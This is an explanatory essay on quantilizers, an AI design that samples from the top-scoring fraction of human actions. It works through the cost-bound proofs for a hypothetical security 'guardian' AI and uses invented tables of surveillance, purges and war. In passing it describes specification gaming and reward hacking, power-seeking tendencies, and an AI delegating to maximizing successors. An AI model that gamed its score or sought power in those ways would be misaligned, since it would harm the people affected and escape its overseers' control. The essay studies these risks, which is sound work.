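# Quantilizer cost bounds when security interventions have heavy-tailed harms

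## What a quantilizer is and why one might be given a security role

A quantilizer is a proposed AI system that chooses its actions partly by copying and partly by optimizing. It takes the actions a trusted source, usually people, might take, ranks them by a score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed the design in 2015. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page dates Taylor's first post to 28 September of that year and describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than a practical one.

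A quantilizer is attractive because it guarantees a limit on the harm its score fails to count. On average, it causes at most 1/q times as much of this harm as the trusted source does, which is ten times as much if it samples from the top tenth of the source's actions and a hundred times as much if it samples from the top hundredth. This limit is reassuring when the source is a careful office worker, but less obviously so when the source is a country's security officials, who usually order inspections and occasionally start wars.

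### Why maximizing an incomplete score is risky

The ordinary alternative to a quantilizer is a maximizer, which takes whichever action scores highest. This works well if the score includes everything people care about, but it almost never does. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's workshop paper on quantilizers, gives the example of an AI told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a smaller, real case. A system trained on the boat-racing game Coastrunners drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost over and over, because that earned more points than finishing the race.

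Making a system more capable doesn't solve this problem. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) point out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a better optimizer is also better at finding loopholes, so improving a game-playing system can make it less likely to win in the way its designers intended.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this worry mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the AI's score, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. In one of their examples, a system recommends content, and people care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total welfare is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The score includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

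The model starts from a ranking rich in diversity and well-being, but an even split among revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being makes the arithmetic easier. Each attribute then starts at 5, for a total of 20. If the AI puts everything into revenue and engagement, and the other two can fall to zero, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each. The measured score rises from 10 to 14.1, while total welfare falls from 20 to 14.1.

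Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such optimization converges, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. If those values are low enough, and if no attribute can change without limit while welfare is maintained, then optimizing any incomplete score eventually pushes welfare below any given level. The lowest values may be tolerable for a recommender, but the attributes missing from the score of a system with police powers might include people's lives and liberty.

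### How a quantilizer chooses

Taylor's answer leaves the score as it is and limits how far the system can chase it. The design has three parts:

- The *base distribution* is the list of actions the trusted source might take, each with the probability that the source takes it.
- The *proxy score* is the stated measure of success. It ranks the actions and leaves out some of what people care about.
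- The *quantile fraction*, q, is the share of the base distribution that the system samples from, counted from the best-scoring action down.

The guarantee concerns a fourth quantity, *cost*, which is the part of an action's harm that the proxy score does not count. Cost is measured relative to doing nothing and is never negative. The guarantee is useful largely because the system needs no information about the cost.

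A quantilizer sorts the actions by proxy score, best first, and goes down the list adding up their base probabilities until the sum reaches q. If the last action would push the sum past q, it keeps only the part of its probability that fits. The quantilizer discards the remaining actions, divides the kept probabilities by q so that they sum to one, and draws an action at random according to them.

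Suppose people would take the best-scoring action 2% of the time, the next best 5% and the third 30%, and let q be 0.1. The first two use up 7 of the 10 percentage points, and the third gets the remaining 3. Dividing these shares by 0.1 gives the quantilizer's probabilities, which are 20% for the first action, 50% for the second and 30% for the third. It takes the first two ten times as often as people do. Whatever the scores, a quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, a limit called the *ratio cap*. The cost guarantee follows from it in a few lines of algebra.

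At q = 1, the system keeps the whole list and imitates its source. As q shrinks toward zero, only the top scorer remains and the system becomes a maximizer, though it can still pick only actions its source had some chance of taking. At values in between, it behaves like what MIRI calls "a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer".

Simpler ways of telling an AI not to overdo things tend to fail. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is for at least one car to be pink. The AI would not stop after painting one car, because more effort can always raise the probability of success, say from 0.999 to 0.9999. Having it accept any plan with a probability above 0.95 doesn't solve the problem either, because that rule also allows plans that reach 0.99999999 by extreme means or that build a second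 AI that maximizes.

A quantilizer is somewhat protected against handing its decisions to a maximizer, because people rarely do this and the ratio cap keeps the quantilizer from doing it much more often than they do. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve its own method in the systems it builds or improved versions of itself. MIRI's argument for the protection also depends on the base distribution. If the officials in it routinely commission powerful automated systems, delegation is no longer rare, and the cap does little to limit it.

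There is little experimental evidence on quantilizers. Carey tested them on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley but earned points for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward. The third was video pinball, with a known trick for trapping the ball. The systems that maximized the faulty score exploited it every time, and the quantilizers beat them on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and pinball tasks. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is more favorable than these results.

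How to train a proper quantilizer is also unsettled. A co-author of a proposal for risk-averse AIs from Forethought, a research organisation, called it an open problem when discussing the proposal.

Best-of-N sampling is a close relative of the quantilizer that is easy to build. It draws N answers from a language model and returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. An answer can be returned only if it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it in N tries is at most N times its ordinary probability, so best-of-N obeys the same ratio cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. In the experiments of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the proxy score kept rising with N, while true quality first rose and then collapsed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces this problem to scoring models that are accurate only on typical answers.

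The remedy in the 2025 paper is to find the peak and stop there, which requires a one-time calibration against samples of the true reward. A stronger model can supply these samples for chatbot answers, but nobody can collect them for wars.

### An AI whose job is to prevent catastrophes

The security role is that of a guardian, an AI whose only job is to prevent disasters such as engineered pandemics or rogue AI projects. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) imagined an ambitious version, a system somewhat smarter than people that would be connected to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. It would block technologies that threatened its mission and hand over control within 200 years. His reason was that technology lets small groups do more and more damage with less money and skill, while governments fall behind in watching them.

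In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin objects that Goertzel's guardian would itself be superintelligent and hard to control. Turchin prefers a narrower system, described as a global surveillance state run by AI, or AI police.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* discusses more modest designs, which carry out bounded orders from people and then stop. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities at or above human level.) Such a system can check with its users before and during a task, and needs only as much power as the task requires. Arbital suggests this might turn the safety problem from "impossibly difficult" into "insanely difficult", while leaving the AI strong enough for the few actions that would change humanity's prospects.

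Taylor connected quantilizers to this role from the start. In 2015, Taylor listed as an open question how an organization with access to superintelligent AI could use a conservative agent, such as a quantilizer, to drastically reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin). One example was shutting down rogue AI projects. In the 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, Carey wrote that it would be nice if some potentially pivotal tasks suited the method, but that "the jury is still out".

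A limit on optimization is appealing here because the surest way for a guardian to raise its score may be very harmful. The score would be something like the probability that no engineered pandemic occurs this year, and the surest way to raise it is to close every biology laboratory and lock up everyone who knows how to run one. A guardian can also always raise the probability slightly further, and each increase may harm other people more than the last.

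Goertzel's design has no limit of this kind. It selects the actions it calculates will best serve its goals, and Goertzel grants that specifying those goals precisely is a hard problem with no perfect solution. The design relies instead on further goals, such as a strong inhibition against doing what a large majority of people would oppose. A quantilizer would replace the selection rule with one that samples from what officials do. Officials who receive a warning about a laboratory nearly always telephone, inspect or suspend a licence, so the quantilizer should mostly stay near those responses.

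The hope assumes, in Carey's version, that a teacher may forget to mention some failures in the stated goal but ought not to leave out mistakes the teacher frequently makes. Human behaviour then supplies the information missing from the score, and the quantilizer mostly avoids whatever people avoid. People in security work usually avoid the worst measures, but governments have sometimes answered perceived threats with mass surveillance, purges and wars, so an accurate base distribution has to give such measures some small probability.

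A quantilizer's safety also depends on who sets q. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance the further one turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Arbital raises the more general concern that an AI that takes orders remains a temptation to its users for as long as they use it. A security chief who has just had a near miss has an obvious reason to push q further for better performance.

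### An invented example

The table describes an imaginary set of security officials. Its numbers are invented round figures that keep the arithmetic easy to follow, not estimates of how often governments go to war. One unit of cost is the uncounted harm of a routine measure, such as an inspection. Coercive measures might be arrests or forced closures.

| Measure | Probability per decision | Cost | Probability × cost | Share of expected cost |
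|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine measures | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.08% |
| Coercive measures | 0.09 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.08% |
| Mass surveillance | 0.009 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.8% |
| Purge | 0.0009 | 100,000 | 90 | 8.2% |
| War | 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 90.8% |
| **Total** | **1** | | **1,100.8** | **100%** |

These officials' expected cost, the average over all decisions weighted by probability, is 1,100.8 units, even though 99 of every 100 decisions cost 10 units or less. War is one decision in ten thousand but accounts for about 91% of the expected cost. If the officials did nothing on the occasions when they now go to war, their expected cost would fall to 100.8 units.

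*Embedded Agency* explains the appeal of quantilizing with a heap of apples. If the heap is large and only one apple is rotten, an apple picked at random is very likely safe. Likewise, a random decision by the officials in the table is very likely harmless. But the analogy covers only how often things go wrong, while the quantilizer's guarantee is about average cost, which also depends on how badly they go wrong. A rotten apple spoils one meal, whereas the rare harmful decision in the table has ten million times the cost of an ordinary one.

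With q = 0.01, the guarantee allows an expected cost of up to 110,080 units per decision, slightly more than the cost of ordering a purge every time. The true figure could be far lower, depending on which measures get the best proxy scores, which the table doesn't show. A guardian that ranks inspections first and one that ranks wars first can have the same base distribution and the same q, so both have the same upper bound of 1/q times the expected cost of human decisions. That bound may offer little protection when human decisions have such a high expected cost.

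## The cost bound, proved and worked through

The proof of the quantilizer's guarantee first shows that the ratio cap holds, then multiplies the cap by cost and sums over all actions. Conversely, Taylor proved that any agent that has the same guarantee against every possible cost must obey the ratio cap. He also proved that the quantilizer gets the best expected proxy score among agents that obey it.

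### The definition, including ties

Write P(a) for the probability that the officials take action a, U(a) for the action's proxy score, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Suppose the list of actions is finite. The quantilizer needs a threshold score, M, which is the lowest number such that the officials' chance of taking an action that scores above M is at most q. (At q = 1 every number meets this condition, so Carey sets M to the lowest score on the list.) Then:

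- Q(a) = P(a)/q if a scores above M
- Q(a) = s × P(a)/q if a scores exactly M
- Q(a) = 0 if a scores below M

Here s is the fraction of the base probability of actions scoring exactly M that fits within q. We get it by subtracting the base probability of all actions scoring above M from q, then dividing by the base probability of those scoring exactly M. In the earlier example, q = 0.1 and people took the three best actions 2%, 5% and 30% of the time, so M is the third action's score and s is (10 − 7)/30, or one tenth.

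*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses this form of the definition, in which actions tied at the threshold share the remaining room in proportion to their base probabilities. Carey puts tied actions in an arbitrary order instead. Suppose the third action is really two measures with the same score, an inspection that officials order 20% of the time and a raid that they order 10% of the time. With proportional sharing, the quantilizer inspects 20% of the time and raids 10% of the time. With an arbitrary order, it puts the whole 30% on whichever measure comes first, which could be the raid. The cost bound holds either way, but proportional sharing might be safer for people living near the laboratory.

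The ratio cap, Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q, holds with equality above the threshold and trivially below it. At the threshold, it holds as long as s is at most 1. Since M is the lowest number that meets the condition, the actions scoring M or higher must have a total base probability of at least q, or a slightly lower threshold would have worked too. The actions at the threshold therefore have enough base probability to make up the rest of q, so s can't exceed 1.

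### From the cap to the bound

Let c(a) be the cost of action a. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions, and the ratio cap limits every term:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ P(a) c(a)

The last sum is the officials' expected cost, so this is the cost bound. Multiplying by c(a) preserves the inequality only because cost is never negative.

This calculation doesn't use the proxy score, so the same bound holds for every agent that obeys the ratio cap, including best-of-N sampling. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the best-of-N cap in a proof about how much reward the method can lose.

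The bound also doesn't require an upper limit on how costly an action can be. Suppose an action costs 2 units with probability 3/4, 4 units with probability 3/16, 8 units with probability 3/64, and so on forever, with each cost double the last and a quarter as likely. There is no largest cost, but the average is 3 units, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most 300 units. The guarantee becomes empty only if the average is infinite, as it would be if each cost were double the last and half as likely. In a comment under *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers from language models, a reader claims that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost is unbounded. The post's author agrees, but the claim is too strong.

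### Limits on how often something happens

Summing the ratio cap over a class of actions bounds the probability of the whole class. If the officials take some action in the class with probability p, the quantilizer does so with probability at most p/q. This bound also covers continuous choices, such as the length of a curfew, where any exact value has probability zero and a cap on single values would be useless.

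Learning theorists call the same condition σ-smoothness. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) defines a distribution as σ-smooth if it makes no set of outcomes more than 1/σ times as likely as a uniform distribution does, and notes that its results extend to other known base distributions. The paper uses the condition to limit an adversary who supplies the data, whereas quantilization uses it to limit the agent.

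For the invented officials, the event version gives these limits:

| Measure | Officials | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine measures | 90% | no limit | no limit |
| Coercive measures | 9% | at most 90% | no limit |
| Mass surveillance | 0.9% | at most 9% | at most 90% |
| Purge | 0.09% | at most 0.9% | at most 9% |
| War | 0.01% | at most 0.1% | at most 1% |
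| **Expected cost** | **1,100.8** | **at most 11,008** | **at most 110,080** |

With q = 0.01, the probability of war can rise from one decision in 10,000 to one in 100. That limit is still fairly strict as a percentage, but the limits on milder measures have mostly gone, because p/q is at least 1 once p reaches q, and a probability can't exceed 1.

This happens to whole classes of measures sooner than to single ones. Mass surveillance, purges and wars together make up 1% of the officials' decisions, so at q = 0.01 the guarantee allows a quantilizer to choose one of these three every time. At q = 0.1 it could avoid routine measures entirely, because non-routine measures make up exactly a tenth of what officials do. At q = 0.5, non-routine measures can fill at most 20% of its decisions, so at least 80% must be routine. To ensure that a quantilizer mostly chooses routine measures, q must be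 well above the share of human decisions that aren't routine.

If a quantilizer never chose the measures that have no limit, it could reach every limit in its column at once, and its expected cost would then be just below the bound.

### Why the guarantee leads to a quantilizer

An agent must obey the ratio cap for every action if its expected cost is to be at most 1/q times the officials' for every non-negative cost function. Let R(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a, and suppose it breaks the cap for some action b, so that R(b) is greater than P(b)/q. Take the cost function that is 1 for b and 0 for every other action. The officials' expected cost is then P(b) and the agent's is R(b), which is more than 1/q times as much, so the bound fails for this cost function.

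For example, an agent that went to war in 2% of its decisions would do so 200 times as often as the officials. If war were the only action with a cost, the agent's expected cost would also be 200 times theirs, which would exceed a bound of 100 times.

If the officials never take b, so that P(b) is zero, their expected cost in the example is zero, and an agent that takes b even occasionally exceeds it by an infinite factor. Carey's version of the theorem therefore gives no lower limit on the performance of an agent that uses an action missing from the base distribution. This restricts a guardian facing a new kind of threat, since the best response may be one that no official would have thought of.

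It remains to find the best-scoring agent that obeys the cap. Compare any such agent with the quantilizer, and for each action consider the product

(Q(a) − R(a)) × (U(a) − M)

Above the threshold, the quantilizer takes each action as often as the cap allows, so both factors are zero or positive. Below the threshold, it never takes the action, so both factors are zero or negative. At the threshold, the second factor is zero. Every product is therefore at least zero, and so is their sum. Q and R each sum to 1, so M cancels out of the total, leaving the quantilizer's expected proxy score minus the other agent's. The other agent's expected proxy score therefore can't exceed the quantilizer's.

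This also explains why a quantilizer picks at random. In the earlier example, with actions that people take 2%, 5% and 30% of the time, an agent that always took the second-best action would take it 20 times as often as people do, so its expected cost could be 20 times theirs. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 has the same cost bound but a higher expected score, because it takes the best action 40% of the time and the second-best 60% of the time.

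Committing to a single action is much worse when there are very many possible actions, each rare in the base distribution. Carey points out that this affects a large family of methods that choose the action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human behaviour. These methods still settle on one action, even though they look like compromises between imitation and optimization, as quantilizers do. As the number of actions approaches a continuum, the chosen action's base probability approaches zero and the possible loss grows without limit.

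Best-of-N sampling spreads its choices, but less efficiently than a quantilizer. With N = 10, there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none of the ten samples comes from the top tenth of the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 always chooses from the top tenth and has the same cost bound.

The theorem's weak point is that it requires protection against *every* cost function, including one that assigns catastrophic cost to telephone calls and zero cost to wars. People who know that telephone calls are harmless could let an agent make any number of them and cap only the dangerous measures. The quantilizer is the best choice for a designer who knows only the average cost under human decisions, but someone who knows more may be able to do better.

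### What the designers have to know

Designers can build a quantilizer without a list of possible harms or any way to recognize a harmful action. The bound holds for all non-negative cost functions at once, including ones nobody has thought to measure.

The bound applies to each cost function separately, which makes it more useful than a limit on one total. If one cost function counts only deaths and another counts only people detained without trial, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes on average at most 100 times as many deaths, and at most 100 times as many such detentions, as the officials' decisions do. The same holds for the harm to any particular neighbouring country or minority, as long as each cost function is never negative.

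The base average is needed only to turn the ratio into an amount. "At most 100 times the human average" is true without any data, but a government deciding whether to switch the system on would want to know 100 times *what*. For the invented officials, the answer is 110,080 units, and calculating it required estimates of the cost of wars and how often officials start them. People need this information to decide sensibly whether to run the quantilizer, even though the quantilizer can run without it.

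### A second reading of the same result

In a post dated 9 January 2016 on LessWrong, Taylor derived the quantilizer in a different way, starting from an unreliable estimate of an action's value. Let V(a) be the action's true value, which nobody can observe, and suppose the proxy score differs from it by at most k on average when officials choose the actions. The designer wants the highest true value that the agent can guarantee, so we assume an adversary sets V to make the agent do as badly as possible while keeping the average error within k.

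The adversary has no reason to make actions better than they look, so every error is an overestimate, U(a) − V(a), which is never negative and averages at most k over the officials' decisions. This overestimate has the same role that cost had before. The adversary does the most damage by placing the entire error on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. If this factor is 1/q, the agent loses k/q in expectation.

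The guaranteed value is then the expected proxy score minus k/q. For a given factor, a quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score, so it also has the highest guaranteed value. Carey also proves the guarantee in this form, where k is the average hidden loss in the human demonstrations.

One advantage of the second reading is that it gives a way to choose q. Suppose officials' plans have proxy scores from 0 to 100, all equally common. The average score in the top fraction q is 100 − 50q, so the guaranteed value is 100 − 50q − k/q. With k = 0.5, the results are:

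| q | Expected proxy score | Possible loss (k/q) | Guaranteed value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |

The best q is 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 raises the expected score by only 4.5 points and lowers the guaranteed value to that of plain imitation. If the score is less accurate, the best q is larger. For example, if k is 2, the best q is 0.2 and the guaranteed value is 80. If k is above 50, no q guarantees a value above zero, and it might be better for a cautious agent not to act.

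If a security chief reduces q from 0.1 to 0.01 for the invented officials, the cost bound rises by 99,072 units. If the proxy score is in the same units, the average score per decision would have to rise by at least that much, nearly the cost of a purge, for the change to improve the guarantee.

### An average, relative to human conduct

The bound limits the average cost but not the cost of the worst single outcome. If the war in the invented example were a hundred times as costly and a hundred times as rare, the officials' expected cost and both bounds would stay almost exactly the same, but the worst decision would cost a billion units instead of ten million. The quantilizer might make that decision on its first day, and the guarantee would still have held, because it concerns the probabilities before the draw.

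The bound also depends on what people do. Suppose a period of panic makes the officials ten times as likely to go to war, so that they choose it in one decision in 1,000. Their expected cost rises from about 1,100 units to about 10,100. A quantilizer that copies them with q = 0.01 may now go to war in up to a tenth of its decisions, at an expected cost of up to about 1,010,000 units. The guarantee of at most 100 times the human average still holds, and the quantilizer's design hasn't changed.

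Sampling from the top-ranked options adds no safety if the base distribution is itself unsafe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves a result about quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over outcomes. Suppose swapping outcomes can map a smaller set of outcomes into n different parts of a larger one. Then for every assignment of scores that makes the quantilizer favour the smaller set, at least n rearrangements of the same scores make it favour the larger one. The paper proves the same tendency for maximizers, and connects it with seeking power because power keeps more outcomes within reach. A human base distribution can counteract this tendency, but only if people rarely seize power themselves.

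In practice, the quantilizer would work from a model of the officials rather than the officials themselves. Carey notes that a trained quantilizer sees only samples from the base distribution and only approximates the ideal choice rule, while the guarantee applies to the ideal rule. The resulting error can matter a great deal for rare measures. If the model makes war ten times as likely as it really is, the quantilizer's limit on the probability of war is also ten times as high, even if the model is almost perfect on inspections.

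*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking a language model to write what a good and capable person would do, then quantilizing over its answers. The model might instead write as someone who only believes they are good. Asking for a more capable person makes the answers more useful, but also makes the model more likely to imitate someone who can do serious damage, or even a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant scientist. The cost bound would still hold relative to the model's answers, but those answers would no longer represent what trusted people do.

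## What counts as a cost, and why benefits cannot be netted off

The cost bound holds for every cost function that is never negative, so someone has to choose one before the bound can describe anything in particular. Taylor suggested the amount by which an action leaves the world worse, on average, than doing nothing would:

c(a) = max{0, E[V(do nothing)] − E[V(a)]}

V is the true value of what happens, as before, and E is the average over whatever is uncertain about the world. An action that leaves things 30 units worse than inaction has a cost of 30 units, while one that leaves things 30 units better has a cost of 0, not −30.

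This floor at zero matters in security because the same government often kills some people and saves others, and would rather report the difference. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) reports 227 deaths from one year of an American military campaign. Suppose the same government also ran addiction clinics that prevented 300 overdose deaths. It could then report that its drug policy had saved 73 lives. An AI that copied this government but ranked strikes above clinics would continue the strikes and drop the clinics, so the figure of 73 would not predict what the AI did.

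### How a netted bound fails

Suppose q = 0.005 and the officials have three options. The score counts neither the harm of the airstrike nor the good done by the relief mission.

| Action | Probability | Effect | Gross cost × probability | Net cost × probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airstrike | 0.005 | 10,000 units of harm | 50 | 50 |
| Relief mission | 0.005 | 9,900 units of good | 0 | −49.5 |
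| Nothing | 0.99 | none | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1** | | **50** | **0.5** |

Dividing the net total by q gives a supposed limit of 100 units. But if the airstrike has the best score, its probability exactly fills the top fraction, so the quantilizer orders an airstrike every time and does 10,000 units of harm, 100 times the supposed limit. Dividing the gross total by q gives 50/0.005 = 10,000 units, which equals the harm done.

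The proof fails for the relief mission. The ratio cap for that action is 0 ≤ 0.005/0.005, which is true. Multiplying both sides by a cost of −9,900 without reversing the inequality gives 0 ≤ −9,900, which is false. The cap limits how often a quantilizer takes an action, but it doesn't require the quantilizer to take the officials' good actions at all.

The error has no upper limit. If the relief mission did 10,000 units of good, the netted bound would be zero, even though the airstrikes would still do 10,000 units of harm. With the same harm and 10,100 units of good, the bound would be −100, which would mean that the quantilizer had to do good on average.

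### Netting inside a single action

Taylor's floor applies after averaging over an action's possible results, so its good and bad results can still cancel. The bound still holds, because an AI that repeats the action repeats both kinds of result. But the bound leaves out some harms that many people would want to count.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) give a medical example in *Counterfactual harm*, in which a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% survive, so both have zero cost under Taylor's function. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so 10% of all patients given it die when they would otherwise have survived. The first treatment causes no such deaths. Richens and colleagues count this harm by comparing each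 patient's outcome with what would have happened to that patient under a default action, and applying the floor before averaging.

Their definition concerns one person at a time. If V is instead the total number of survivors, a war that is certain to kill 1,000 people and save 1,000 others has no cost, even with the floor applied to each outcome. Applying the floor to each person separately and adding up the results gives a cost of 1,000 deaths.

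The cost bound holds for all these versions because none can be negative. The person-by-person version is the right one if the guarantee is supposed to protect the people a security measure falls on. It is also the hardest to estimate. As Richens and colleagues point out, outcome statistics alone can't show who would have lived otherwise, and that is harder to work out for a war than for a drug trial.

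### Ordinary actions with large side effects

Taylor worried that most ordinary human actions might be either very good or very bad because of their distant side effects, and that a superintelligent system could predict which. Ordinary behaviour would then have a high expected cost and an equally high expected benefit that cancels it, but a quantilizer might keep most of the cost without the benefit. MIRI acknowledged this weakness when it announced Taylor's paper.

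Suppose an official can make a routine telephone call at any of a million moments. Through long chains of accidents, half of these calls eventually save 1,000 lives and half cause 1,000 deaths. The official can't tell them apart, so each call has an expected effect of zero and a cost of zero. A system that could trace the chains would assign half the calls a cost of 1,000 lives and the other half a cost of zero, for an average of 500. With q = 0.01, the bound would then be 50,000 lives per call, fifty times the harm from the worst call.

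The quantilizer may do little net harm in practice. If the proxy score is unrelated to the distant effects, the best-scoring hundredth of the calls will contain about as many good ones as bad ones, and the effects will still roughly cancel. But the score could happen to favour the bad calls, and a bound of 50,000 lives can't rule that out.

Side effects on this scale may be normal. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, note that driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, which can change which child a couple conceives, and then everything that child does. They estimate that an action affecting 700,000 days of people's lives has probably changed a conception. A one-day curfew in a city of 700,000 people would affect that many days.

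MacAskill and Mogensen use this to attack the common moral view that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to do good. On that view, the unforeseeable harms and benefits of an errand don't cancel, so people should do as little as possible. The philosopher Nye argues similarly that such effects undermine even rules that only make serious harm difficult to justify. A cost function with a floor has the same asymmetry, since it counts the deaths an action causes and ignores the lives it saves. This doesn't stop a quantilizer from acting, because it doesn't use the cost function to choose actions, but it can make the guaranteed cost bound too large to be useful.

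*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a related problem for AIs that are penalized for changing the world. If small actions have large and chaotic effects, a strong penalty stops the AI from doing anything, while a weak one allows serious harm as well as harmless changes in the weather.

One way out is to count only harms that investigators could trace to a measure within, say, five years. The bound also holds for that cost function, and people could hope to estimate its average, but the bound would give no protection against later harms. MacAskill and Mogensen may be right to reject the idea that unforeseeable effects don't matter morally, but a limit on traceable deaths is still worth having.

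### What a net average can guarantee

An action's *hidden reward* is the part of its true value that the score omits, and it can be positive or negative. Carey worked out what any agent can guarantee when designers know only that the net average of the hidden reward over the officials' decisions is at least −k. The best strategy depends on how good or bad a single action's hidden reward can be.

Suppose no action has a hidden reward above some ceiling b. The shortfall from that ceiling is never negative and averages at most b + k, so the quantilizer's average shortfall is at most (b + k)/q. Subtracting b gives a limit on its hidden loss:

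(b + k)/q − b

When b = 0, this limit is k/q, as in Taylor's original result. Carey proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee for any ceiling, but that guarantee may still be weak. In the airstrike example, k is 0.5 and b is 9,900, so the limit is 1,970,200 units, 197 times the harm the quantilizer actually does.

Now suppose hidden losses have a limit, L, but hidden benefits don't. A maximizer is guaranteed at least the best available score minus L, and an imitator is guaranteed at least the officials' average score minus k. A quantilizer that discards some actions has a worse guarantee than the maximizer unless all the actions it keeps are tied for the best score, because the hidden benefits could all belong to discarded actions while every action it keeps has the full hidden loss L. It would then lose as much as a maximizer could, and have a lower score. Carey's proof shows that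 no strategy's guarantee exceeds a weighted average of the maximizer's and the imitator's, so mixing them can't beat the better one. If the officials' average score is 50, the best score is 100 and k is 0.5, maximizing gives the better guarantee as long as L is below 50.5. A government would need to be very confident to put that low a limit on the hidden harm of a war.

If neither losses nor benefits have a limit, only exact imitation of the officials has any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the officials do and another less often. An adversary can assign a huge loss to the first action and a compensating benefit to the second. In the airstrike example, the airstrike could do 10 billion units of harm and the relief mission 10 billion minus 100 units of good. The officials' net average would still be 0.5, but the quantilizer would do 10 billion units of harm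 per decision.

Security decisions look most like this last case, since they can start wars or prevent pandemics. Quantilizing can still have a useful guarantee here if designers know the gross average, which counts hidden losses and ignores hidden benefits. The quantilizer's hidden loss is then at most that average divided by q, however large the benefits might be. A government that keeps only net figures can't calculate this bound. Carey concludes that in theory quantilizing has useful guarantees only when hidden reward has a ceiling, but this conclusion assumes that designers know only the net average.

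### Carey's experiments

In Carey's tests on the car, the hopping robot and video pinball, each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate only the best-scoring fraction of recorded human play. Carey compared each one with a network trained on all the recordings and with a standard reinforcement learning system that maximized the faulty score.

| Task | Recordings | Faulty score | True measure | Quantilizers against imitation |
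|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the goal quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopping robot | 3,835 | Forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Clearly better at q = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
| Video pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

Carey's description of the methods gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, while the results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

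Quantilizing worked best on the hopping robot, where it had no guarantee. Carey's explanation is that the human runs with the most forward lean were also better runs, so the score was a decent guide within the range of what people did. In theory, quantilizing should have worked best on pinball, the only task where hidden reward had a ceiling, as trapping the ball could only lose points.

A shortage of recordings may also have affected the results. The top 1% of 3,835 robot runs is about 38 runs, but the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four, and a network is unlikely to learn pinball from four games. The experiments therefore tested imitation from small samples as much as they tested the theorems.

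Later experiments with best-of-N sampling from language models also support the general worry about selecting too hard. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites work in which combining several scoring models reduced the problem without eliminating it. But a chatbot's answers don't normally kill or save thousands of people, so these results are weak evidence about cases where harms and benefits that large cancel each other out.

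### Whether doing nothing includes the catastrophe

Cost depends on a comparison with doing nothing, which can be defined in several ways. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes the world as it was when the AI started from the world as it would have become had the AI done nothing. For a guardian, the second world may include an engineered pandemic that the first does not.

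Take the invented officials again, and suppose that every measure they order removes the threat that prompted it. If cost is measured against inaction with all its consequences, every measure gets credit for the harm it prevents:

| Expected harm if nobody acts | Officials' expected cost | Cost bound, q = 0.01 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,100.8 | 110,080 |
| 100,000 | 990 | 99,000 |
| 9,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
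| 9,990,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

The quantilizer behaves the same way in every row. In the last row, its guaranteed cost is zero, even though it may still go to war in one decision in 100. Anyone can make the guarantee look better by exaggerating the threat.

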